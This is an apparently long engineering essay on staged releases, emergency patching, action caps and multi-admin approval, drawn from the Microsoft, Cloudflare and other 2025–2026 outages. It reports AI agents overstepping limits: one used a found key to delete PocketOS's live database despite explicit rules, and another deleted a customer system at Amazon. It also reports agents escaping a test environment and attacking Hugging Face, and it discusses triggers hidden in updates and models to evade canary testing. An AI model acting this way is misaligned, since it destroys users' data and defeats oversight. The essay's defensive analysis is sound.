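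Microsoft had divided the gateway into thousands of capacity units, which should have kept the failure local. In iTnews' *Microsoft says three-month-old bug behind global M365 outage*, Lamanna said the divisions had not held "due to a separate issue", which he did not describe. According to the final report, once North American capacity ran out, the traffic moved to other regions and overloaded their servers too. Dividing the machines did not prevent the automation from sending one region's load to another.

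Recovery was slow partly because Microsoft's usual tools for reversing a release could not quickly undo one from several months earlier, so engineers had to write an update that restored the previous code. El Cronista's *Microsoft explains, step by step, how its major global outage happened* (2026) lists five steps for each server: remove it from service, restart it, install the update, restart it again and return it to service. Waiting traffic overwhelmed some servers as soon as they returned. Mint (2026) reports that engineers eventually treated large groups of servers together, sometimes more than half of a region. A stage that large would ordinarily be dangerous, but a bad update could do little further harm to servers that were already down.

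The responders also struggled to share what they knew. They exchanged more than 11,000 messages in 11 separate chats, according to internal memos described in Claims Journal's *Microsoft Declares 'Code Red' After Historic Outage, Internal Memos Show* (2026).

In Britain, the outage affected hundreds of hospitals, doctors' practices and community health services and disrupted urgent cancer referrals, according to IBTimes Australia's *Microsoft Outage Explained* (2026). The article also cites an estimate of about $7 billion in losses from Anderson Economic Group, a consultancy. The outage also impaired automated defence. Microsoft's email protection was slower to remove malicious messages from inboxes because it lacked current threat information, and some users who clicked a link saw a button that let them skip the safety check. Administrators had trouble updating their lists of blocked senders.

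### Why three clean months proved so little

A traffic peak or a transfer from Teams affects all the servers at about the same time, so running a change on a thousand servers for one ordinary day provides little more evidence about such conditions than running it on ten. The relevant sample size is the number of days, even when a change has run on thousands of servers for more than three months. By the rule of three, a hundred days without a failure show only that failures happen on fewer than about 3% of days, which is still consistent with a failure every five weeks.

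Waiting longer is therefore an inefficient way to find faults that need rare conditions. An operator would have to wait three years to rule out, with 95% confidence, a failure that happens once a year on average. A bake time should be long enough to cover ordinary work cycles, such as a weekend, a monthly upgrade or the busiest hours of the day. Engineers have to create rarer conditions deliberately.

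One way to test servers under load is to send extra traffic to a few canaries until each carries the load it would have if half the fleet were down. If the canaries fail, the remaining servers can take over at once. Microsoft plans to include its newest servers with the most cores in load tests and to use traffic closer to real conditions, according to IT之家's *微软公布 Outlook 全球宕机最终报告* (2026).

Defensive software needs this kind of test more than most software does. Its load is heaviest during a large attack, when alerts arrive from many machines at once, and a defect like Microsoft's would be most likely to appear then. Engineers can replay the records of a past attack at several times their original speed to see whether the orchestrator keeps up.

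Microsoft's other planned repairs are meant to limit how far such a failure spreads, rather than remove its cause. By the end of 2026 it intends to move Teams traffic only in the region where a fault occurs. In early 2027 it plans to divide the gateway servers into separate pools for each service, so that trouble with Teams can't block email. It will also make its failure zones smaller, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft's Outlook outage came down to a perfect storm* (2026). These seem the right priorities, because testing will never create every combination of conditions. They also require more spare capacity, since a region that can't borrow servers from its neighbours needs more of its own.

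Staged releases are still useful despite the outage. Canaries would have caught the CrowdStrike fault within minutes, and probably the Cloudflare fault too. They are good at finding faults that appear soon after installation, on a noticeable share of machines, under ordinary conditions, but a clean trial is only weak evidence that an update has no other kinds of fault.

### Updates that wait until the release is complete

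The defect in Microsoft's gateways happened to take effect only after every server had it, but an attacker can produce the same delay on purpose. A malicious update can be programmed to behave normally until a certain date. It can check the name of the region or machine and stay inactive on anything that looks like a test. It can also wait for a signal that the attacker sends only after learning, perhaps from the vendor's release notes, that the last customers have installed it. A trigger planted in a model doesn't need a preset date, because the attacker decides when to supply the word or pattern that activates it.

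More canaries don't help here, because the rule of three assumes that whatever makes the fleet fail could equally happen to a canary during the trial. An attacker makes sure that it doesn't by not using the trigger until later, so even three thousand clean canaries provide almost no evidence that no such trigger exists.

Engineers can make it harder for malicious code in an update to go undetected. They can set the clocks on a few isolated test machines several months ahead, which would expose code that simply waits for a date within that period. They can also choose the canaries secretly and change them for each release, so that malicious code cannot identify them by name. Each of these methods catches only the kinds of trigger that the engineers have thought of.

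Differences between segments help even when nobody has guessed the trigger. If the south stays one release behind the north, and releases come every four weeks, a malicious change will reach the south four weeks after the north. During those four weeks, an attacker can hit only half of the substations. The attacker can hit all of them by waiting, because the next release will probably contain the same code, but the wait gives defenders more time to discover the change.

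Running different software versions in the north and south permanently offers more protection. The south could stay on a long-lived version that receives only small security fixes, each short enough for someone to inspect, while the north takes every new feature. Malicious code hidden in a large feature update would then never reach the south. However, the vendor would have to maintain both versions, and the south would miss some improvements in detection. An intruder with full control of the vendor's build system could also tamper with both versions.

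Microsoft's two gateway systems, which have different designs, show the value and difficulty of such an arrangement. Teams and the file-sharing services SharePoint and OneDrive moved to the gateway without the defect and recovered earlier. Exchange Online could not move "for scale reasons", according to Office Watch's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026), so most customers had no email for almost a day. A second version protects a service only if it can carry that service's load. Capacity is less of an obstacle for software that runs on each substation's own computer, because the southern computers do not have to take over work from the northern ones.

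Monitoring should also continue after the last stage. The utility can leave a few dozen substations of different types on the old version as a comparison group, and keep the old model running in shadow elsewhere for some weeks. If the new model flags 500 computers for isolation and the old one detects nothing unusual, staff have good reason to suspect the new model. The utility should remain able to return to a version several months old, and practise doing so, since Microsoft's tools worked only for recent changes.

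Even good monitoring may be too slow to prevent the damage. Defender isolated the QNET workstation in about two minutes, and a fleet could go offline just as quickly if all its computers received the same trigger at once. A monitoring system that checks every five minutes might not raise the alarm until every northern computer was offline. If the south runs a version without the trigger, its staff will still have working computers and can disconnect their region from anything it shares with the north.

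## Security fixes that cannot wait

Spreading a release over a month is reasonable for a new detection model but not for an urgent security fix. Until a machine has the fix, attackers can use the flaw against it, and publishing the fix shows them where to look. If the utility sent the fix to 30 substations and then waited three days, the other 2,970 would be vulnerable all that time. This is the most serious objection to staged releases, and it is stronger now than it was a few years ago.

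### How soon attackers arrive

Google's threat researchers track the average time between a patch's release and the first attacks on the flaw it fixes. That time fell from 63 days in 2018 to minus one day in 2024, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. The estimate for 2025 is minus seven days, meaning that attacks began on average a week before the patch came out.

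The average can include only flaws that somebody exploited, so it leaves out the many that nobody did. It also doesn't settle whether to stage fixes. If attackers have already had a flaw for a week, another half-day lengthens the exposure by only about 7%, but the hours after publication are more dangerous than those before it because far more attackers use a flaw once it is public.

Attacks can rise steeply once a flaw is announced, as they did with PHP2Shell, a pair of flaws in PHP made public in October 2026. PHP is a programming language behind up to 70% of websites, and the flaws let an attacker run code on a web server without logging in. Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, reported thousands of attempts in the hours before the announcement, tens of thousands in the next 45 minutes and hundreds of thousands within two hours, according to ITPro's *CISA urges federal agencies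 to patch after PHP exploits observed*. On 21 October CISA urged everyone to patch immediately. On 26 October it listed the flaws as exploited and gave federal agencies until 29 October to fix them.

Most of these attempts probably failed. According to MeriTalk's *CISA Sets Oct. 29 Deadline for Federal Agencies*, CrowdStrike had seen only testing, probing and unsuccessful attacks by 23 October, because an attacker had to adapt the method to each target's version of PHP and other software. The security company Check Point later reported attacks on its own security gateways going back to 30 October, nine days after the fix. Some of these attackers installed back doors or destructive tools (Infosecurity Magazine's *PHP Releases Patches to Fix 18 Vulnerabilities* (2026)). An operator that spent a day rolling out the fix in stages would probably have been safe, but nobody could have known that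 on 21 October. The React flaw of December 2025 left less time. Amazon saw two Chinese state-linked groups exploiting it within hours of publication, according to Techzine's *React2Shell exploited hours after discovery* (2025).

UA.News' *CISA confirms exploitation of two critical PHP vulnerabilities*, which relays a TechCrunch report, says that the PHP flaws had been known for two years, but PHP's maintainers had left them unfixed because they knew of no practical way to exploit them. In 2026, specialists at Calif found one with the help of an AI model. CISA (2026) warns that AI may further shorten the time between a patch's release and exploitation of the flaw it fixes. The figure of minus seven days is for 2025, so it doesn't reflect any effect of this year's models. Defenders use the same models too. OpenAI says it spent two months helping to coordinate the response to the PHP flaws,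 with protections ready before the public announcement (MeriTalk's *CISA Urges Immediate Patching of Critical PHP Flaws*).

For many organisations, staging is a small part of the delay in patching. The median time to fully fix a flaw on CISA's list of exploited vulnerabilities was 43 days in 2025, according to Verizon figures in CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way*. An organisation that takes six weeks would gain more from knowing in advance which of its machines run PHP than from cutting half a day of staging.

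### The Cloudflare outage of December 2025

Cloudflare's attempt to protect customers from the React flaw started the outage that cut off 28% of the applications behind its network for about 25 minutes. The post-mortem by Cloudflare (2025) describes a more complicated failure than a simple case of haste compromising safety.

Cloudflare's firewall stores the contents of each web request in memory while it checks them for attacks. It stored at most 128 kilobytes per request, but many React applications accept requests of up to 1 megabyte, so engineers began gradually raising the limit to match. During the rollout they noticed that an internal tool for testing firewall rules didn't support the larger size. Customers' traffic didn't depend on the tool, so the engineers switched it off, using the settings system that reaches the whole network within seconds.

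Switching off the tool caused the outage. The tool relied on a rule that told the firewall to run another set of rules. Engineers disabled the rule with a kill switch they had used before, but never on a rule of this type. Cloudflare's older proxy skipped the rule as intended, then tried to read the results the rule would have produced. There were none, so the proxy returned an error to the visitor. The bug had gone unnoticed for years. Customers on the newer proxy, which was written in another programming language and did not have the bug, were unaffected.

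Cloudflare was therefore already releasing the urgent change in stages, and the harm came from a housekeeping change, switching off the tool. Automated alerts led Cloudflare to declare an incident three minutes after that change. If engineers had first switched the tool off on 1% of servers for ten minutes, they would very likely have found the bug with almost no loss of security.

Engineers reversed the change at 09:11 UTC, and the reversal reached the whole network within a minute. That is a good reason to keep a fast channel for restoring settings that the fleet was running shortly before. The kill switch in this incident was riskier than restoring earlier settings because it put the servers into a state they had never been in.

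The threat to customers was real. Between 3 and 11 December, Cloudflare's rules against the React flaw matched 582 million requests, some of them from security companies' scanners, according to the company's *React2Shell and related RSC vulnerabilities threat brief* (2025).

### Working out the choice

Suppose an operator with ten regions has an urgent fix. There is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the fix is harmful and disables every region that installs it. Each region without the fix has a 0.5% chance of a breach per day, and a breach costs as much as an outage. If the operator releases the fix everywhere at once, the expected cost is

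0.001 × 10 = 0.01 region-losses

Now suppose the operator releases it over a day, to one region immediately, three more after eight hours and the last six after sixteen. The average delay is half a day. If the first region reveals any harm, the expected cost is

(10 × 0.5 × 0.005) + (0.001 × 1) = 0.026 region-losses

Staging has 2.6 times the expected loss of instant release, because the added risk of a breach outweighs the protection against a bad fix. But this assumes that losing ten regions together is only ten times as bad as losing one. If it is *L* times as bad, the expected loss from instant release is 0.001 × *L*, and staging has the lower expected loss when *L* is more than 26. Under the earlier rule that losses grow with the square of the number of regions down, *L* is 100 and staging is clearly better.

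A faster schedule changes the result. If the operator waits 20 minutes between stages instead of eight hours, and watches the last group for another 20, the whole release takes an hour and the average delay is half an hour:

(10 × 0.5/24 × 0.005) + (0.001 × 1) ≈ 0.002 region-losses

This is a fifth of the cost of instant release, even if losing all ten regions is no worse than losing ten separately.

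More generally, staging is cheaper when the average delay *d*, in days, satisfies

*d* < *h*(*L* − 1) / (*nr*)

where *h* is the chance that the fix is harmful, *n* the number of regions and *r* each region's daily chance of a breach. With these figures, the operator can afford an average delay of about four hours if *L* is 10, and about two days if *L* is 100. If attacks are ten times as likely to succeed, the limits fall to 26 minutes and just under five hours.

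So far we have treated breaches as independent. But an automated attack could breach every unprotected region at once, causing the kind of large, simultaneous losses that staging is meant to prevent. The last column below assumes a 0.5% daily chance of such an attack.

| Release | Expected cost if losses simply add up | If losses grow with the square | If, in addition, one attack hits every unprotected region |
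|---|---|---|---|
| Instant | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Over a day | 0.026 | 0.026 | 0.2 |
| Over an hour | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.009 |

In the last column, the day-long schedule costs twice as much as having no stages, so the objection to staging is right about slow schedules for this kind of flaw. The one-hour schedule has the lowest cost in every column.

These results assume that the harm from a bad fix can be detected in the first region within 20 minutes. That would have been true of CrowdStrike's faulty rules and Cloudflare's December change, but not of the defect in Microsoft's email gateways. If one harmful fix in five went undetected in the first region, the first-column figure for the one-hour schedule would be about 0.004, still less than half the figure for instant release. The 1 in 1,000 figure is also a guess, and probably too low for a fix that engineers wrote overnight. A higher figure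 would favour staging.

### Blocking the attack while the fix goes out

An operator can often reduce the exposure before it installs the fix. Cloudflare's firewall began blocking attacks on the PHP flaws at 03:02 UTC on 21 October, before the patches came out (EconoTimes, *Cloudflare Enabled PHP Firewall Protections Before Oct. 21 Fixes*, 2026). If a block like this stops nine attacks in ten, the loss from the day-long schedule falls from 0.026 to 0.0035.

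The block could itself cause an outage, so it also needs to be released in short stages. Releasing it over an hour adds about 0.002 to the total, which is still below the 0.01 for instant release. A bad firewall rule is also usually easier to undo than a bad patch, because it doesn't change the software on the machines behind the firewall. Cloudflare normally has new rules record matching traffic for a while before they block anything, but rules in its emergency releases start blocking at once, as its *Changelog* (2026) shows.

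Blocks don't work against every flaw. In 2026, Cloudflare's *Changelog* warned that a firewall could not block several of the flaws newly disclosed in React and Next.js, a related framework, and that rules against others might break customers' applications. Attackers also look for ways round a block. In December 2025, Cloudflare had to add rules after finding that some attacks on React could bypass the first ones.

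Disconnecting the vulnerable system is cruder but more reliable. Britain's NCSC advised organisations that could not patch PHP immediately to consider taking their systems offline, according to ITPro's *Update issued for critical PHP vulnerabilities*. Good segmentation makes this much easier. A utility could close its remote-access gateways for a day while the substations ran on their last settings, but a hospital might not manage without its patient portal for that long.

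### The most exposed machines first

CISA's directive of June 2026 sorts flaws by four questions: whether the machine is reachable from the internet, whether attackers are known to be using the flaw, whether they can automate the attack and whether it gives them full control. If the answer to all four is yes, a federal agency has three days to fix the flaw and must check for signs of a break-in. At one large agency, only 1% of flaws fell into this group, and 60% could wait for the next system upgrade.

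The directive makes patching less urgent for machines deep inside a network. According to Help Net Security's *CISA orders federal agencies to “patch smarter”* (2026), CISA reasons that intruders there mostly exploit stolen passwords and weak settings, which segmentation and stronger logins address better than patches do.

Suppose two of the ten regions in the example have systems on the internet and account for 80% of the total risk of a breach. The operator tries the fix in a quieter region for 20 minutes, then installs it in the two exposed regions, while the rest wait an average of half a day. The expected loss is about 0.006, compared with 0.026 when every region waits an average of half a day. The quieter region goes first because a harmful fix that started in the exposed regions would disable the machines that customers use most.

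Three days leaves enough time for either schedule. CISA's accompanying guidance is stricter, recommending that critical patches be installed within 2 to 24 hours of a flaw's listing, according to Inside Privacy, but a one-hour release fits within that too. Being ready to start is harder. Tod Beardsley, who once ran CISA's list of exploited flaws, wrote on LinkedIn that he doubted more than a hundred agencies could meet a three-day deadline. *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026), an article by lawyers on Mondaq, calls the deadlines "bordering on unrealistic". They become binding on 7 December 2026.

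### A break-glass release

Sometimes even an hour is too long, for example when an attack is already spreading from region to region. A *break-glass procedure* is a pre-arranged emergency route around normal approvals, with a record of every use. For the utility, it could work like this:

1. An engineer requests an emergency release, naming the flaw, the exact file, the regions and the reason why the one-hour schedule is too slow.
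2. Two other people approve it, from different teams and through separate login services.
3. The release system grants permission for that file and those regions only. The permission expires after two hours, without anyone having to remember to cancel it.
4. One test machine of each hardware type installs the file ten minutes before the rest. Every machine still checks the signatures.
5. The next working day, somebody who took no part in the decision reviews it.

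The procedure shortens the waiting periods but keeps the checks that take only minutes. Without the expiry date, old permissions would accumulate, and an attacker who stole one could use it months later. The emergency route can reach all 3,000 substations, so it belongs in the utility's inventory of authorities.

Staff also need to have access to the emergency route when other systems are down. In both of its 2025 outages, Cloudflare found that its own access controls kept engineers from the tools they needed. The company protects its internal systems with its own products, so a network failure could also stop engineers from repairing the network. Only a handful of people could use Cloudflare's emergency route, and it gave them few tools. The company has since built backup ways to authorise staff for 18 key services. Wider access makes repairs faster but gives attackers more accounts to steal,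 which is another reason to require two approvers.

### When emergencies become routine

Real emergencies are becoming common. Besides its work on PHP in October 2026, Cloudflare issued emergency firewall rules for the web server nginx in May and for Next.js in August. Cloudflare (2026) announced protection against a flaw in Ruby web applications on 20 November. Beardsley expects three-day deadlines to be frequent as well.

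Each emergency may justify a fast release, but when nothing goes wrong, staff can wrongly conclude that fast releases are safe. By the rule of three, even 50 harmless emergency releases are consistent with a failure rate of up to 6%. Teams with deadlines then start using the fast route to save time. If an instant release has a 1 in 1,000 chance of disabling the fleet, two releases a year carry an annual risk of 0.2%, and weekly releases carry about 5%.

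At Cloudflare the fast route was simply the normal one for settings, though the company later concluded that such speed was "rarely necessary".

To notice the drift, an auditor should count how many releases skipped a stage, whatever their label. Cloudflare's ordinary firewall release of 25 August 2026 included a new rule that started in blocking mode, which a count of releases marked "Emergency" would miss. (Cloudflare may have tested the rule internally first.) The records of the emergency route contain other warning signs:

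| What the records show | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Emergency releases increase but exploited flaws do not | Staff are avoiding the normal wait |
| The fix was ready a week before the request | Poor planning created the emergency |
| Approvals arrive within seconds and nobody ever refuses | The approvers are not reading the requests |
| Staff keep renewing the same permission | The normal route lacks something they need |

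A fixed limit on emergency releases might make staff hesitate during a real attack. It seems better to let them proceed and hold a review after, say, the third emergency release in a quarter. If most requests are about waiting times, the utility can make the one-hour schedule an ordinary option for security fixes, so that fewer teams need the emergency route. The utility should test this change to its release system as carefully as any other. Cloudflare (2026) traces an outage on 20 February 2026 to a change meant to replace a risky manual process with a safer, automated one.

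## Caps and approvals for automated actions

A faulty model can have a valid signature and show no problems at any stage of its release, so an operator also needs to limit what automation can do when it is wrong. An *action cap* limits how many machines, or how much capacity, automation may affect in a given time without further approval. The cap works even if the model, policy and update are all wrong, provided that a separate system enforces it. That system only has to track the number of machines or amount of capacity affected, so it doesn't have to assess whether an isolation is justified.

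### Instructions and limits

In April 2026 an AI agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, an American company that makes software for car-rental firms to manage bookings. Its founder, Jeremy Crane, described the event in posts quoted in Information Age's *Gone in 9 seconds*. The agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in a test environment when it hit a credential problem. It found an access key for PocketOS's cloud provider, Railway, and used it to delete, in nine seconds, the storage volume that held the live data.

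Crane had given the agent explicit safety rules, and it broke them. "System prompts are advisory, not enforcing," he wrote, according to The Indian Express' *‘No warning, no confirmation’*. Written rules are input to the model, so they can fail whenever the model's judgement does. Railway's servers, however, could have rejected or delayed the command regardless of the agent's output.

*Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, by Abdelwahab, gives Railway's account. The key gave access to everything in the customer's account. Railway also offered keys limited to one project, but Abdelwahab concedes that its website didn't make the choice obvious. Customers had 48 hours to undo the deletion of a volume through the website, but a deletion ordered by a program took effect at once. Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to deletions ordered by programs. It also recovered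 the data, so early reports that three months of bookings were permanently lost are out of date.

Crane blamed both suppliers, Railway more than Cursor, and some people on social media blamed Crane. Railway had already built the right limit but left a route around it. An operator of automated defence can avoid leaving such a route by putting the counter in the gateway that holds the credentials for a region's machines, so that every order must pass through it. The cap should not be in the policy file that the orchestrator reads, because one bad edit could then change both the threshold for isolation and the limit on isolations.

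### Which actions may run alone

How tightly to restrict an action depends on how many machines it reaches and how hard it is to undo.

| Action | How to undo it | Suggested rule |
|---|---|---|
| Read logs or raise an alert | Nothing to undo | Runs alone |
| Isolate one office computer | Remotely, in minutes | Runs alone, but counts towards the cap |
| Suspend one user on every device | Remotely, in minutes | Runs alone, with a cap on the number of users |
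| Isolate many computers in a region | Remotely, if the management link still works | Runs up to the cap, then needs a person |
| Change software on control computers | Possibly a visit to each site | Needs a second person |
| Erase devices or delete data | Only from a separate backup | Needs a second person and a delay |
| Open a breaker or stop a pump | Depends on the physical process | Staff on site can refuse |

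Much useful work falls in the first row. At Amazon, the team behind the AI coding tool Kiro uses an agent to investigate faults in its own service. *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* (Somarouthu, 2026) reports that 96.9% of the agent's actions only read information. The agent has read-only access to the team's cloud accounts, and an engineer decides what to do about its findings. In one case it posted a diagnosis less than 14 minutes after an alarm at 2:33 on a Sunday morning. An agent that also made repairs would need broader access, but the example shows that an operator can automate much of the diagnostic work before granting it.

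An earlier incident with Kiro shows why a cap on numbers isn't enough. In December 2025, engineers let Kiro change a system that Amazon's customers used, and it chose to "delete and recreate the environment". The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to delete and recreate a customer-facing system* cites four people who told the Financial Times that the interruption lasted 13 hours. A cap on the number of machines would not have helped, because the agent deleted only one environment.

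Amazon disputed the story. It blamed user error, specifically a role with the wrong permissions, and argued that any tool or manual action could have caused the same problem. It said the interruption was brief and affected one service, which customers use to track their spending, in one of 39 regions. The Financial Times had also reported a second outage involving AI. Amazon called that claim entirely false, and a spokesperson later said the second event happened in another part of the company, according to GeekWire's *Amazon pushes back on Financial Times report blaming AI coding tools*. A senior employee had told the newspaper that the outages were "small but entirely foreseeable". Gizmodo's *Amazon Reportedly Pins the Blame for AI-Caused Outage on Humans* noted that an AI agent made the error in this case, though it agreed that a person could have made the same one.

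The two accounts are largely compatible, because the permissions allowed the deletion and the agent chose it. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for access to live systems, which could stop a bad deletion whether a person or an agent proposed it.

### Fifty thousand machines in ten regions

Suppose an operator has 50,000 machines in ten equal regions, and automation may isolate at most 2% of a region per hour. Each region has 5,000 machines, so its cap is 100 machines per hour. If a faulty detector flags every machine, the automation isolates 1,000 of them in the first hour instead of 50,000.

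The cap can also hold back a justified response. Suppose a worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine, starts on one machine in a region and doubles every ten minutes. The number of infected machines reaches the cap after

*t* = 10 × log₂ 100 ≈ 66 minutes

If the detector recognises the worm before it has infected more than 100 machines, the automation can isolate all of them at once. If recognition takes 76 minutes, about 200 machines are infected and the automation can isolate only 100 of them. At the same rate of doubling, the other 100 would infect the rest of the region in about 56 minutes, just before the hourly allowance renewed. A person therefore has to be ready to raise the cap within minutes.

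| Hourly cap per region | Isolated by a faulty detector in the first hour | Time for the worm to reach the cap |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% (25 machines) | 250 | 46 minutes |
| 2% (100 machines) | 1,000 | 66 minutes |
| 8% (400 machines) | 4,000 | 86 minutes |

Quadrupling the cap also quadruples the damage from a faulty detector, but gains only 20 minutes against the worm. A low cap that staff can raise quickly is therefore better than a high one. A low cap should also rarely delay routine isolations. If the detector normally isolates one machine in 1,000 each day, a region has about five isolations a day, far below even 25 an hour.

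Staff need warning before the automation has to stop. If isolations rise as fast as the worm spreads, an alarm at a quarter of the cap gives them 20 minutes, the time isolations take to double twice. Staff, but not the orchestrator, should have permission to raise the cap for one region, to a stated number and for a limited time, using a procedure like the break-glass one for urgent fixes.

An hourly cap slows the isolations a fault causes but doesn't limit their total. At 2% an hour, a faulty detector that nobody noticed on Friday evening would have isolated the whole fleet by late Sunday. The operator can also limit how many machines may be in isolation at once. If that limit were 5% of a region, the isolations would stop after two and a half hours. The system should also count isolations over the last 60 minutes rather than by clock hour, or it could isolate 100 machines at 10:59 and another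 100 at 11:00.

A separate cap for the whole fleet limits the damage from a faulty detector without weakening the response to most worms, because a worm usually starts in one place, while a faulty detector usually makes mistakes everywhere at about the same time. With a fleet cap of 300 isolations an hour, a region under attack could still use its full allowance of 100, but a faulty detector could isolate only 300 machines an hour across all ten regions instead of 1,000. An attack on all ten regions at once would reach the fleet cap sooner, which is another reason to have people on call.

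### Keeping a minimum running

A percentage cap treats every machine alike, but isolating two computers does much more harm if they are the only two on a hospital ward. A minimum-capacity rule instead limits actions according to how many machines would remain in service. This is called a *disruption budget* in Kubernetes, a widely used system for running programs across many servers.

The Kubernetes documentation page *Disruptions* describes three copies of a program on three servers, with a budget that requires two copies to be available at all times. To restart the servers, an administrator first empties one of them. Kubernetes starts a replacement copy on another server and blocks further removals until the replacement is ready. When the administrator empties the second server, which now holds two copies, Kubernetes removes one and blocks the removal of the other. The remaining server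 has no room for a replacement, so the restarts cannot continue until the administrator adds a server. A hospital could similarly require that two of the three workstations on each ward stay connected.

Unplanned failures also count against the budget. If one of the three copies has already crashed, Kubernetes won't allow a planned removal of another. This protects the service but can obstruct repairs. By default, Kubernetes waits for a malfunctioning program to recover before removing it, so an administrator may be unable to empty the server it runs on. The documentation recommends a setting that lifts this restriction. The hospital would also need an exception for a workstation that is spreading an infection, but a person should probably decide when to use it because nurses may still depend on the machine.

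The budget applies only to removals that go through Kubernetes' eviction system. Anyone with permission to delete the copies directly can bypass it.

### Split and exhausted allowances

If ten agents work in one region and each may isolate 100 machines an hour, together they can isolate 1,000 an hour. The gateway should therefore count the machines affected across all agents. It should also count different actions together if they have the same effect, since repeatedly restarting a machine takes it out of service just as isolation does.

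Agents may also combine their powers in unplanned ways. Tsipursky's opinion article *AI Infrastructure Needs Authority Budgets Before Agents Get the Keys* recommends limiting how much power an agent can use without a person's approval. He warns that agents which share credentials and tools can do more than any single permissions screen shows. His example is an incident in which OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. The evaluation organisation METR found that roughly 1,200 agents, which were meant to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through a shared message board. About 700 took part in the attack.

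An attacker can also exhaust a region's cap on purpose by making 100 harmless machines look infected, and then release the real worm. Reserving part of the cap makes this harder. For example, the automation could use 70 isolations on machines flagged only by the detector and keep the other 30 for cases that a separate rule confirms. A minimum-capacity rule has a similar weakness, because an attacker who crashes one of the ward's three workstations prevents the automation from isolating either of the others. The system should alert someone immediately when it reaches any of these limits, since this usually means that the detector has failed or an attack is under way.

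### A second administrator

After the Stryker attack, CISA urged organisations to limit each administrator's reach, use logins that resist phishing, and require a second approval for wipes and for changes to applications, scripts, roles and settings. CISA based this advice on guidance about Intune that Microsoft (2026) had issued four days earlier, and said that the principles apply to other device-management software. *Best Practices* (2026) from Health-ISAC, through which healthcare companies share security information, also recommended a second approver for all destructive commands. CISA did not recommend a limit on how many devices could be wiped. Without one, two careless administrators, or an attacker with both their accounts, could still erase the whole fleet.

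Microsoft's *Use access policies to require multi admin approval* explains the procedure in Intune. An administrator requests a wipe and gives a reason. A member of a designated group then approves or rejects the request. If it is approved, the first administrator must confirm it before the wipe begins. Even a Global Administrator cannot approve their own request, and a request expires if nobody acts on it within three days.

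But a single stolen account may be enough to get around an approval requirement. Reinhard (2026), an Intune specialist, writes in *Multi Admin Approval in Intune* that a Global Administrator can create a second account, add it to the group of approvers and use it to approve the first account's requests. He also writes that requiring approval for wipes would have stopped the Stryker attack. That seems too optimistic if, as reported, the attackers had made themselves Global Administrators. An operator could close this gap by letting someone outside IT control the list of approvers, and by making new approvers wait a week before approving anything.

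Approvers can also start approving requests out of habit. Intune doesn't notify them of new requests, and in March 2026 an administrator complained to Microsoft that staff had to contact approvers themselves to get a wipe approved. An approver who gets such messages from a trusted colleague every day may stop reading the requests. Intune's rule makes this more likely because it covers every wipe, even of a single lost phone. It might be safer to let each administrator wipe a few devices a day without approval and require a second person's approval only for larger numbers, with the number of devices shown prominently in the request.

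Until June 2026, Intune's approval rule applied only to people. A program with its own credentials could order a wipe without approval. Similarly, Railway's customers could delete a volume without the delay, and Kubernetes users can delete copies without regard to the budget. Each limit covered the usual route to an action but missed another, so an auditor should list every route to each dangerous action. Reinhard (2026) reports in *Intune Multi Admin Approval Now Enforced on Graph API Calls* that Intune now rejects a program's request until a person has approved it, and that programs cannot approve requests. Administrators can exempt a program if a second administrator agrees, but Reinhard warns that every exemption is a way round the rule.

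Automated defence has to act within seconds, so an operator that required similar approval for isolation would probably have to exempt the orchestrator. The cap would then be the main limit on the orchestrator.

### Agents as control automation

Hochstein, a software engineer, argues in *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming* (2026) that an AI agent doing operations work is a form of control automation, like an aircraft's autopilot. The agent observes a system and acts to keep it healthy. Hochstein was responding to Boris Tane, the founder of a company in this field, who wants agents to handle incidents first and call a person only when they are stuck. Companies already sell this service. ResolveAI's agents respond to incidents first and close the ones they can, according to Business News This Week's *ResolveAI Launches SRE-1 Production AI Model*.

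Hochstein expects agents to fix many incidents. He worries about the rare incident that is too complex for them, in which they try several repairs and make matters worse before a person joins in. People would then have to understand both the original fault and everything the agents had changed, perhaps while the agents kept making changes.

Conventional automation can also make an outage worse, as when Amazon's health checks repeatedly removed working equipment in October 2025. But engineers can read a conventional program to find out what it will do, whereas an agent chooses its own steps and may use whatever it finds along the way, as one did with the key at PocketOS. Abdelwahab adds that a person who notices a mistake usually stops and asks for help, while an agent tends to keep going. Hochstein thinks that better models will be even harder to predict, but that is a guess, and better models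 should also make fewer mistakes.

Current models still have trouble with difficult incidents. In ResolveAI's own test on 49 cases it selected for their difficulty, a single investigation by its new model succeeded 38.8% of the time. The test measured diagnosis rather than damage. *Can Claude Fix Itself?* (Palcuie, 2026), a talk by a reliability engineer at Anthropic, describes Claude as superhuman at reading logs but weaker at telling causes from coincidences. An agent that mistakes a coincidence for a cause may try to repair something that was working.

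The outages at Amazon and PocketOS were small, and there is no public record yet of the large incident that Hochstein predicts. Microsoft said that its November 2026 outage was unrelated to AI agents, according to IBTimes UK's *Senior Engineer Cites Reported 15-Hour Microsoft Outage to Argue AI Cannot Replace* (2026).

An operator can prepare for Hochstein's scenario by capping the number of repairs an agent may attempt, as well as the number of machines it may change. In TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026), engineer Sudhakavya Bodapati Venkata describes how an agent can compound a wrong decision by taking further actions based on it. After two failed repairs, the gateway could withdraw the agent's permission to change anything and call an engineer. Staff also need one switch that withdraws this permission from every agent, so that agents don't interfere with their repairs.

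### Refusal on site and physical limits

People at a site may know things that no detector can pick up, for instance that a surgeon is using the computer about to be isolated. A hospital could give theatre staff a minute to refuse an isolation by pressing a button on the wall. The button should be separate from the computer so that malware there cannot trigger it. Each refusal should cover one machine for a limited time, during which the hospital can block that machine's connections to other wards.

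Some limits don't depend on software. A spring-loaded relief valve opens when the pressure gets too high, whatever command the controller has sent. Some industrial controllers accept a new program only while somebody holds a key switch in the right position. A slow motor on a dam gate may need hours to open it fully, which acts as a cap that no administrator can raise.

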